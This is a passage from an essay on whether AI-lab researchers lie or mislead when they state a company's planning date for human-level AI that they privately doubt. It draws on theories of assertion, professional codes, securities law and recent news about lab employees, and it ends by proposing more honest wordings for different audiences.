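Stokke's definition leaves a different gap, because people often convey new information by taking it for granted. In Stalnaker's example, Alice says she can't come to a meeting because she has to pick up her sister at the airport. If Bob didn't know she had a sister, he does now. Judith might tell the visitors, "When human-level AI arrives in 2030, other labs will need our tools." She has asserted that other labs will need the tools and presupposed the date. Strictly, she may not have said that the AI is coming, so the definition doesn't clearly apply. But the visitors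 will still believe the date, and they are less likely to question it because she didn't present it as something to discuss. Judith's memos, which reason from "since AI will match human researchers by 2030", could have the same effect on readers outside the team.

Keiser (2020), in *The Limits of Acceptance*, makes a more general objection. Stokke's verdicts depend on what counts as an assertion and what belongs to the "official" common ground. Keiser considers several ways of defining these terms precisely but finds none that gives a clear, non-circular test. This is a problem when Judith talks to someone who partly knows how the lab works, such as a contractor or a former employee. It is less serious when she talks to the visitors, who don't know that the date is an assumption.

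### The teacher who doesn't believe her lesson

Some philosophers think a person may properly assert something she doesn't believe, even to listeners who don't know she doesn't believe it. Jennifer Lackey's main example is Stella, a devout Christian who teaches fourth grade. Her faith leads her to believe in creationism, but she recognizes that the scientific evidence against it is overwhelming and thinks she has a duty to teach what the evidence supports. So she tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. Most people who hear the story agree with Lackey that Stella does nothing wrong.

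Lackey calls one kind of assertion without belief a "selfless assertion." According to Tebben's *Selfless Assertions and the Knowledge Norm*, the speaker must have good evidence for what she says, say it because of that evidence, and fail to believe it only because of something other than evidence, such as faith.

If Stella really asserts something she believes is false, the usual definition of lying seems to make her a liar unless it requires an intention to deceive. Few people would call her one, and this may be the best reason to keep that requirement. She wants her pupils to believe what the evidence supports and has no wish to mislead them.

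One reply is that Stella does believe what she asserts. John Turri gave people stories like Lackey's and asked what the speakers believed. When he left out the statement that the speaker lacked the belief, most participants said the speaker believed, and even knew, what she asserted. When he included it, most still said she believed it. Tebben objects that these participants ignored part of the story. Lackey stipulates that Stella doesn't believe in evolution, and an experiment about how people interpret her can't show that such a person is impossible.

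Turri's stronger reply is that Stella speaks for her school. An advertising copywriter who writes "This toothpaste will freshen your breath" hasn't asserted anything about toothpaste himself, since the company makes the claim through him. Perhaps the educational establishment asserts the theory of evolution through Stella in the same way. Tebben answers with the example of Bruno, who is depressed and believes that his future will be miserable, but knows that this belief is a product of his illness. Based on the evidence, including his loving family and stable job, he tells his wife that he has a happy future ahead of him, and he is honestly trying to inform her. Bruno represents no institution, so selfless assertion can't always be speaking for someone else.

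It is less clear how to describe Bruno's state of mind. Engel has suggested that selfless asserters accept what they say. Tebben instead describes them as committed to its truth, and argues that knowledge requires this kind of commitment, not belief. On that view, Stella knows that humans evolved, so she meets even Williamson's standard.

Judith can't use Stella's defence, because the evidence is what makes her doubt the premise. If she told the visitors what she thought the evidence supported, she would say that human-level AI probably won't arrive by 2030. Tebben's view of knowledge doesn't help her either, because her evidence is too weak for her to know that the premise is true, however committed to it she is.

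The defence does fit another kind of employee, such as a researcher who has studied the forecasts and concludes that they make human-level AI by 2030 about 95% likely, but who can't bring himself to believe it because the idea seems absurd when he looks out of the window. If he tells visitors that it is very likely, he is reporting his evidence honestly. Coxon's complaint that OpenAI staff had not "deeply internalized" the stakes may describe some people like this, who could talk honestly about the danger without feeling it.

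Judith might borrow Turri's suggestion and say that she was only speaking for the lab. This would work if she read out a press release. That would leave the question of whether the lab itself was lying, which is the problem of group belief that Lackey raised with her tobacco company example. But the visitors asked a researcher what she was working on, and they will probably give her answer extra weight because she is an expert. She can't accept that weight and also claim that she was only speaking for the lab. She could make it clear whose claim it was by saying "The roadmap says 2030."

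### Papers whose authors don't believe them

A related question arises in philosophy, where academics often publish arguments for controversial conclusions that equally competent colleagues reject. In "Philosophy Without Belief" (2019), Zach Barnett considers the view that this disagreement should make them stop believing those conclusions. If they stop believing but keep defending the conclusions, they seem insincere. Barnett suggests that a philosopher can sincerely hold the view she reaches when she sets the disagreement aside and looks only at the arguments.

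This could protect someone at a lab from the charge of lying if she finds the case for 2030 convincing but lowers her estimate to 50% because other experts disagree. She could argue for the date in a seminar and mean what she said. It wouldn't protect Judith. If part of her 25% comes from deferring to her colleagues, setting their opinions aside would only lower her estimate.

Alexandra Plakias goes further in "Publishing without Belief" (2019). She argues that there is nothing wrong with publishing philosophical work one doesn't believe, since an author's state of mind doesn't make an argument better or worse. Işık Sarıhan replies that an author's lack of belief can matter, because the reasons for it may bear on the argument. If an author knows of a serious objection and leaves it out, readers are worse off. This reply seems especially strong in the case of Judith, who could explain in some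 detail why she expects slower progress but never mentions it to the visitors.

Haixin Dang and Liam Kofi Bright extend the defence to scientists, arguing that it can be appropriate to publish a paper even if its main conclusions are false, unjustified and not believed by its authors. One of their examples is the early work of the physicist William Henry Bragg. Science succeeds over the long run partly because scientists propose ideas before they have good grounds for them, and others then test those ideas. If all scientists waited until they knew their conclusions were true, many useful ideas would appear late or never.

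Will Fleisher calls the attitude behind such papers *endorsement*. Researchers endorse a theory when they commit themselves to developing and defending it, and he says they can rationally do this without believing the theory if it is promising enough. He is less permissive than Dang and Bright about the rest of a paper. A researcher may advocate a theory she doesn't believe, but she should believe the claims she offers as evidence for it. For example, a chemist who defends a theory she doubts still can't report a temperature she thinks is wrong.

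His distinction is useful for risk premises because the same sentence can fall on either side of it. When an AI researcher publishes a long argument that human-level AI will arrive by 2030, on a forum where critics will answer, she is advocating a position, and her readers know it. When the visitors hear Judith mention the date, they treat it as information from somebody in a position to know rather than as a theory to test, much as another chemist would treat the temperature.

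The academic defences also depend on readers being able to check what they read. Scientists can repeat a published experiment, and philosophers can check each step of an argument. Judith's visitors can do little of this, because the most relevant evidence may be in systems that the lab hasn't released. If she is wrong, no rival team will read her answer and correct it. So the defences by Plakias, Dang and Bright cover some of what lab employees write, such as research papers and contributions to public debates, but very little of what they say to people who came to find out what is going to happen.

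### What ordinary people call a lie

In 1981, the linguists Linda Coleman and Paul Kay gave people short stories and asked how far each speaker had told a lie. The speaker's belief that the statement was false mattered most, followed by an intention to deceive, and then by whether the statement was actually false. Judith believes her answer to the visitors is false but may not intend to deceive them, so people would probably regard it as a lie, but not a typical one.

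Later experiments conflicted on the last of these features. In 2015, Angelo Turri and John Turri found that participants were reluctant to say someone had lied if he thought his statement was false but it turned out to be true. Alex Wiegmann and colleagues replied the next year with experiments in which people did call such statements lies. They suggested that the phrasing of the questions had influenced the earlier participants.

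This disagreement matters for predictions. If a lie has to be false, nobody can say today whether Judith has lied, because the answer depends on what AI can do in 2030. If human-level AI arrives by then, she will have told the truth by accident. But a visitor who learned tomorrow that she had given the date a 25% chance would already have a complaint, because it would be about what she thought when she spoke.

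None of these experiments involved a premise that a team had agreed to plan from. A researcher could test such a case by giving participants Judith's story with her credence set at 25%, 50% or 80%, and telling some that she was speaking to teammates and others that she was speaking to visitors. If Stalnaker's account describes how people think, the audience should matter a great deal at 25% and much less at 80%. Participants might also refuse to believe that Judith doubts what she says, as many of Turri's did with the teacher. That would suggest that visitors find it hard to imagine someone saying such a thing at work without believing it.

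### "We are planning for human-level AI by 2030"

Judith could avoid most of these problems by saying "We are planning for human-level AI by 2030" instead. This is a true statement about the team. Judith, Tom and Ingrid all believe it, so none of them is lying or insincere on the belief account. They also know it, as Williamson requires. By Stokke's definition, they are proposing to add something true to the common ground. On Schiller's account, they are signalling that others can rely on them to act as though the team has this plan, which it does.

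The visitors could still draw a false conclusion from it. People usually plan for what they expect, so a visitor may infer that the team thinks human-level AI will probably come by then. Suppose he thinks the team is equally likely to have chosen the date because its members are about 80% confident in it or to have chosen it for convenience, with its members only about 25% confident. He should then guess that Judith's confidence is about 53%. That is much closer to the truth than the 90% he would have assumed from "Human-level AI is coming by 2030", but still twice her real figure.

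"Planning for" is misleading partly because it has two meanings. A city can plan for a flood without expecting one this year, but a couple planning for a baby in March expects the baby. The first meaning would make Judith's team sound more cautious than it is, because the team has dropped work that would be useful only if human-level AI came later. A city preparing for a flood would not drop the work that is useful only if the flood doesn't come. "We are planning as if human-level AI will arrive by 2030" describes the team better, because it makes clear to the visitors that the date is an assumption and that the team has staked its work on it.

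If a visitor asks Judith whether she thinks it will really happen, "2030 is our planning date" would be an evasion, because he is asking what she believes. She can tell him, "Probably not. I'd put it at one in four, but some of my colleagues would put it much higher."

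## What does honesty require with colleagues, readers, officials and investors?

Judith might say "Human-level AI is coming by 2030" to a teammate, in the introduction to a paper, to a job candidate, to a government official and to an investor. Her estimate is 25% each time, but her audiences know different things about her and will use the claim differently.

The teammate knows the date comes from the roadmap, so she owes him no explanation unless he is new. The paper's readers see only the sentence, and they may cite it in their own papers, whose readers will have even less idea where it came from. The candidate is deciding whether to turn down another job, and if he joins, he will start work thinking that everyone he met believes the date. The official may spend public money or write rules, so any mistakes the official makes will affect people who never heard Judith. The investor may pay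 more for the lab's shares if he thinks powerful AI is close, and Judith may own some of those shares.

Everyone except the teammate is likely to take the sentence as Judith's own judgement and to hear it from several of her colleagues.

### Ten experts or one

Suppose the official initially thinks there is a 20% chance of human-level AI by 2030, which is odds of 1 to 4. She doubles her odds each time an expert says it is coming, which is right if experts are twice as likely to say so when it is true as when it is false. If ten experts who reached their views independently all say so, she should double her odds ten times, which multiplies them by 1,024. Her odds are then 256 to 1, a probability of about 99.6%.

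If the ten experts are employees of Judith's lab who are all repeating the roadmap, the official should double her odds only once, to 2 to 4, a credence of about 33%. An employee who would give the roadmap's date whatever she privately thought is as likely to give it when it is false as when it is true, so her statement is no evidence for it. The one doubling accounts for the managers' decision to adopt the date, and it is justified only if they relied on evidence. If they chose 2030 to fit a budget cycle, the official should stay at 20%.

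This mistake could change her decision. Suppose she is considering a programme that is worth its cost only if the chance is above 50%. She should reject it at 33%, but at 99.6% she will approve it without much thought.

Repeating the roadmap can also hide evidence against the date. Suppose that four of the ten employees privately expect human-level AI by 2030, six don't, and each decided independently. If they all gave their own opinions, the official would double her odds four times and halve them six times, ending at 1 to 16, or about 6%. Real colleagues read the same results and discuss them, so she should lower her odds by less than this, but she should still lower them rather than raise them, as she did after hearing ten identical statements.

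She could make the same mistake with ten employees who sincerely believe the date, if they all took it from one forecast by their managers. She would still be counting one source ten times. To prevent this, the employees would also have to tell her where their view came from.

### Lawyers and ministers

Some professions have rules about what people may say on behalf of someone else. A defence lawyer can argue for a client she thinks is guilty. But under Rule 3.4(e) of the American Bar Association's model rules, she may not "state a personal opinion" at trial on whether an accused person is guilty or a witness is credible (reproduced in Association of Corporate Counsel, *Fairness to Opposing Party & Counsel*, 2022). She also may not claim personal knowledge of the disputed facts unless she is testifying as a witness. The model rules bind lawyers only in states that adopt them, as Kansas has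 (Kansas Courts, *Rule 3.4*).

So the lawyer can tell the jury "The evidence shows that he was at home that night", but not "I've known him for years, and I believe him." This restriction also protects clients whose lawyers doubt them, because if lawyers could vouch for their clients, jurors would notice when a lawyer didn't.

When Judith gives visitors the date, they hear something closer to the forbidden sentence.

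British government ministers must defend decisions even if they opposed them. Under the October 2025 text of the Cabinet Office's *Ministerial Code*, ministers can argue freely in private but must maintain "a united front" once they have reached a decision. They must also keep one another's views confidential. According to the Institute for Government's *Collective responsibility*, this convention dates from the 18th century, and a minister who cannot abide by a decision should resign. Someone who knows the convention and sees a minister defend a new railway on television learns what the government has decided, but not whether she argued for it.

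The convention covers decisions, but it does not let ministers misstate facts. Under the same code, they must give Parliament "accurate and truthful information", and the prime minister expects anyone who knowingly misleads it to offer to resign. A minister who thinks the railway is a waste of money can still defend the decision to build it, but she can't tell Parliament that it will cost £10 billion if she believes it will cost £20 billion. Judith can likewise defend her team's decision to plan for 2030. But "Human-level AI is coming by 2030" is a prediction, like the cost of the railway, and loyalty to the team doesn't excuse asserting it if she doesn't believe it.

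The public can also learn when the convention doesn't apply. The Institute for Government explains that David Cameron, then prime minister, let ministers campaign on either side of the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. He told them in a letter that the usual rule still covered all other EU business. A lab could similarly announce that its staff are free to disagree in public about one of its risk premises, such as when powerful AI will arrive.

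This might even make the lab's staff more persuasive. Between 2016 and 2018, Boris Johnson, then foreign secretary, published articles that departed from government policy, and the prime minister, Theresa May, did not discipline him. When ministers can dissent without punishment, their support for a policy is better evidence that they agree with it. If outsiders knew that Judith's colleagues could openly doubt the roadmap, they would have more reason to believe the colleagues who defended it.

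A drawback of the convention is that the public seldom finds out what ministers think. Under the code, they should normally decline interviews for academic research and opinion surveys, because someone may report their views in a way that conflicts with their duties. A lab that copied this rule would make it very hard for anyone to study what its staff believe.

### Investors

US securities law directly addresses companies that say "we believe". Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, filed a registration statement, the document a company must submit before selling shares to the public. In it, Omnicare said it believed its contracts complied with the law. The US government later sued Omnicare over payments it had allegedly taken from drug manufacturers, and pension funds that had bought its shares also sued.

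In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But anyone who says "I believe" is stating that she holds the belief, and that statement is false if she doesn't. The Court added that even a sincere opinion can mislead investors if the speaker leaves out important facts about its basis. One example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer.

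Suppose Judith's lab wrote "We believe human-level AI will arrive by 2030" in a registration statement. If its directors did not believe this and had picked the date only to give every team the same deadline, the sentence would be false even if the AI arrived by then. If they did believe it but knew that most of their researchers did not, they might still mislead investors by leaving that out.

A court would then have to decide whose beliefs count as the lab's, the question on which Lackey and Gilbert disagree. The Supreme Court did not need to answer it, because the pension funds accepted that Omnicare's opinion was sincere. Its ruling concerns share offerings, so it would not apply to what Judith tells visitors.

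### Do lab staff have a known role?

The official who meets Judith's team may not know that the team has a position to defend, and she may not hear from anyone who disputes it. A juror, by contrast, knows that the defence lawyer works for the accused, and he will also hear from the prosecutor. A minister who defends the railway has to answer the opposition.

Some lab employees, such as press officers, have a familiar role, and people don't expect them to give their private opinion of a product. A researcher's role is less clear, because she may publish a paper, help recruit a colleague and brief an official in the same week, and each audience usually takes her for an independent expert.

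The economist Tom Cunningham's departure from OpenAI in September 2025 shows that even staff can be uncertain about the role. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) summarizes a Wired report based on unnamed sources. The sources said Cunningham wrote in a farewell message that his team was torn between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI. Some also thought the company had become more cautious about publishing work on economic harms such as job losses.

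OpenAI denied suppressing research. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff he did not want the company to avoid hard subjects, but said OpenAI was "an actor in the world" as well as a research institution, and so had to take responsibility for outcomes. A spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, said the company had expanded its economic research, and that the team's "rigorous analysis" helped policymakers and the public understand AI's effects.

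Cunningham's reasons for leaving are also in doubt. The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) lists him among senior staff who left because OpenAI was moving resources from long-term research to its chatbot. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, rejected that description of the company too, saying that most of its computing power and investment still went to foundational research. Cunningham may have had both reasons. He now works at METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do.

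Kwon's and Friedlander's descriptions of OpenAI's work are compatible, but they would lead people to read one of its papers differently. Readers who think of the team as researchers will assume it would have published any unwelcome result it found, while those who think of it as part of a company with interests to protect will wonder what it left out. The company could still mislead readers by publishing only its encouraging results, even if every sentence in the paper were true and the team believed all of it.

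When listeners don't know a speaker's role, they guess. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has repeatedly warned that AI could automate a large share of white-collar work. eWeek reports that David Sacks, the White House's special adviser on AI, accused the company of "fear-mongering" to get regulation that suited it. Someone who agrees with Sacks will think Anthropic would give these warnings whether or not they were true, and so will learn nothing from them, even if Amodei is sincere.

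If outsiders suspect that everyone at the lab is reciting the roadmap, they will discount what Judith says and also what her colleague Ingrid says, even though Ingrid gives the 2030 date an 80% chance. So people at a lab who believe its roadmap also benefit if their colleagues say when they are speaking for the company.

### "Views my own"

Many employees write "views my own" on their social media profiles to let readers know that their employer isn't responsible for their posts. The notice makes Judith's position worse if she repeats the 2030 date there, because she is then explicitly claiming it as her own opinion. It may also encourage readers to count her as an independent source, although she got the date from the same roadmap as her colleagues.

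Such notices are less convincing from senior people. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) says that employees who take part in politics personally "speak for themselves and not OpenAI". The company was responding to questions about its president, Greg Brockman, who had supported Leading the Future, an outside political group. It acknowledged that such activity can make people wonder what OpenAI believes. The distinction may be clear to Brockman, but an official who meets him can't easily set aside his role at OpenAI.

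A notice also doesn't settle what an employee is allowed to say. In February 2025, Benjamin De Kraker, an engineer at xAI, posted a ranking of AI models by coding ability, with his company's unreleased Grok 3 below OpenAI's model. According to Futurism's *Poster's Paradise*, he said xAI had told him to delete the post or lose his job. He called it a "harmless personal opinion" and resigned. By his account, xAI objected that merely mentioning the model revealed confidential information, although Elon Musk, xAI's founder, had announced it more than a month earlier.

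A more serious dispute about confidentiality followed in the autumn of 2026, when OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes the company as saying a thorough investigation had found that they violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information". EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) reports the researchers' reply that their work with outside safety groups was part of their jobs. Dent's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* (2026) reports that they also warned the firings could have a "chilling" effect on other employees.

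The two sides disagree about how the researchers handled information, not about whether they could express an opinion, and outsiders can't yet tell who is right. But opinions and confidential information are hard to separate in conversation. Judith is giving an opinion if she tells an official "I'd put it at one in four", but if the official asks why and she answers "Our last two training runs were disappointing", she has probably revealed a secret. An employee who isn't sure which information is confidential may decide to say only what is in the roadmap.

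Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), staff are always free to report concerns to outside authorities, such as regulators or Congress, and the company promises not to retaliate against anyone who does so in good faith. But it counts leaks of confidential information to the media as misconduct. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called the policy the most comprehensive whistleblowing policy at any frontier AI company. AIWI campaigns for such companies to publish their policies.

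But the policy is for people who want to report misconduct or a safety risk, and Judith's 25% only expresses disagreement with a date. OpenAI reminds its staff that if colleagues made a decision in good faith and after proper debate, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong." This is sensible, but someone who disagrees still needs to know what she can say when an outsider asks for her opinion.

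A lab could adopt a one-sentence policy: "Staff may tell anyone how likely they think any of our premises is to be true, as long as they don't reveal confidential information." Or it could follow the lawyers' rule, forbid all staff to give personal estimates, and tell the public that it has done so. Either would be better than an unwritten rule under which believers talk freely and doubters decline to comment. Under that rule, outsiders would hear only from people who agreed with the lab, and anyone who knew about the rule could identify the doubters by their silence.

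### Wordings that cost little

Judith can usually avoid misleading people by changing a few words, but which words depends on the mistake the listener is likely to make.

| Listener | Likely mistake | Honest wording |
|---|---|---|
| A teammate | None, unless he is new | "Since we're planning for 2030, the tool has to be ready by March." |
| A reader of a paper | Thinking the date is one of its findings | "We assume human-level AI by 2030. Our test results do not depend on this." |
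| A job candidate | Thinking everyone at the lab believes the date | "The roadmap assumes 2030. I think that's probably too early, but ask the others." |
| An official | Counting ten employees as ten sources | "2030 is the company's planning date. The colleagues you met yesterday work from it too." |
| An investor | Thinking the company expects AI by then | "We plan as if human-level AI will arrive by 2030. Our researchers' own estimates range from 25% to 80%." |

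Judith doesn't have to volunteer her 25% estimate to everyone, because once listeners know that the date is an assumption, they can ask what she thinks. She has more reason to offer it to the candidate or the official, who may be about to make a high-stakes decision and may not realize that the staff disagree. If the lab has forbidden her to share it, she can at least truthfully say, "I can't give you my own view."

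It would help if believers and doubters at the lab both said "the roadmap assumes". If only Judith said it, her colleagues would soon work out that she had doubts, and she might stop saying it. If Ingrid says it too, colleagues can't tell from the phrase what either of them believes, and Ingrid can still add "and I think it's right".

### Would this make work impossible?

A team that added a disclaimer to every mention of 2030 would waste a lot of time, and readers would stop noticing the disclaimers. Some public statements also have to be short. A chief executive with 20 seconds on television can't explain how her company chose its planning date.

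But Judith needs a disclaimer only when her listener doesn't already know that the date is an assumption, might act on it, and would otherwise be badly wrong about what she thinks. Most of what she says at work is to teammates and needs no disclaimer. In a paper or a talk, one sentence at the start is usually enough. Ingrid needs to say less than Judith because the flat prediction is closer to Ingrid's own view. The chief executive can just say, "We're planning as if it will happen by 2030."

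A harder objection is that honest wording could weaken a good cause. Suppose Judith wants the official to prepare for human-level AI, and fears that the official will do nothing after hearing "probably not by 2030". Judith would be more likely to get the money if she made the flat prediction.

Judith can make the case for preparing without claiming that human-level AI will arrive by 2030. If the official faces costs like those in the earlier calculation, Judith can tell her, "It probably won't happen by 2030, but I'd put it at one in four, and if we aren't ready it will cost ten times as much as preparing now." That will still have been a good reason to act even if human-level AI hasn't arrived by 2031. If Judith says flatly that it is coming by 2030, then by her own estimate she has a 75% chance of being proved wrong, and the official may not listen the next time.
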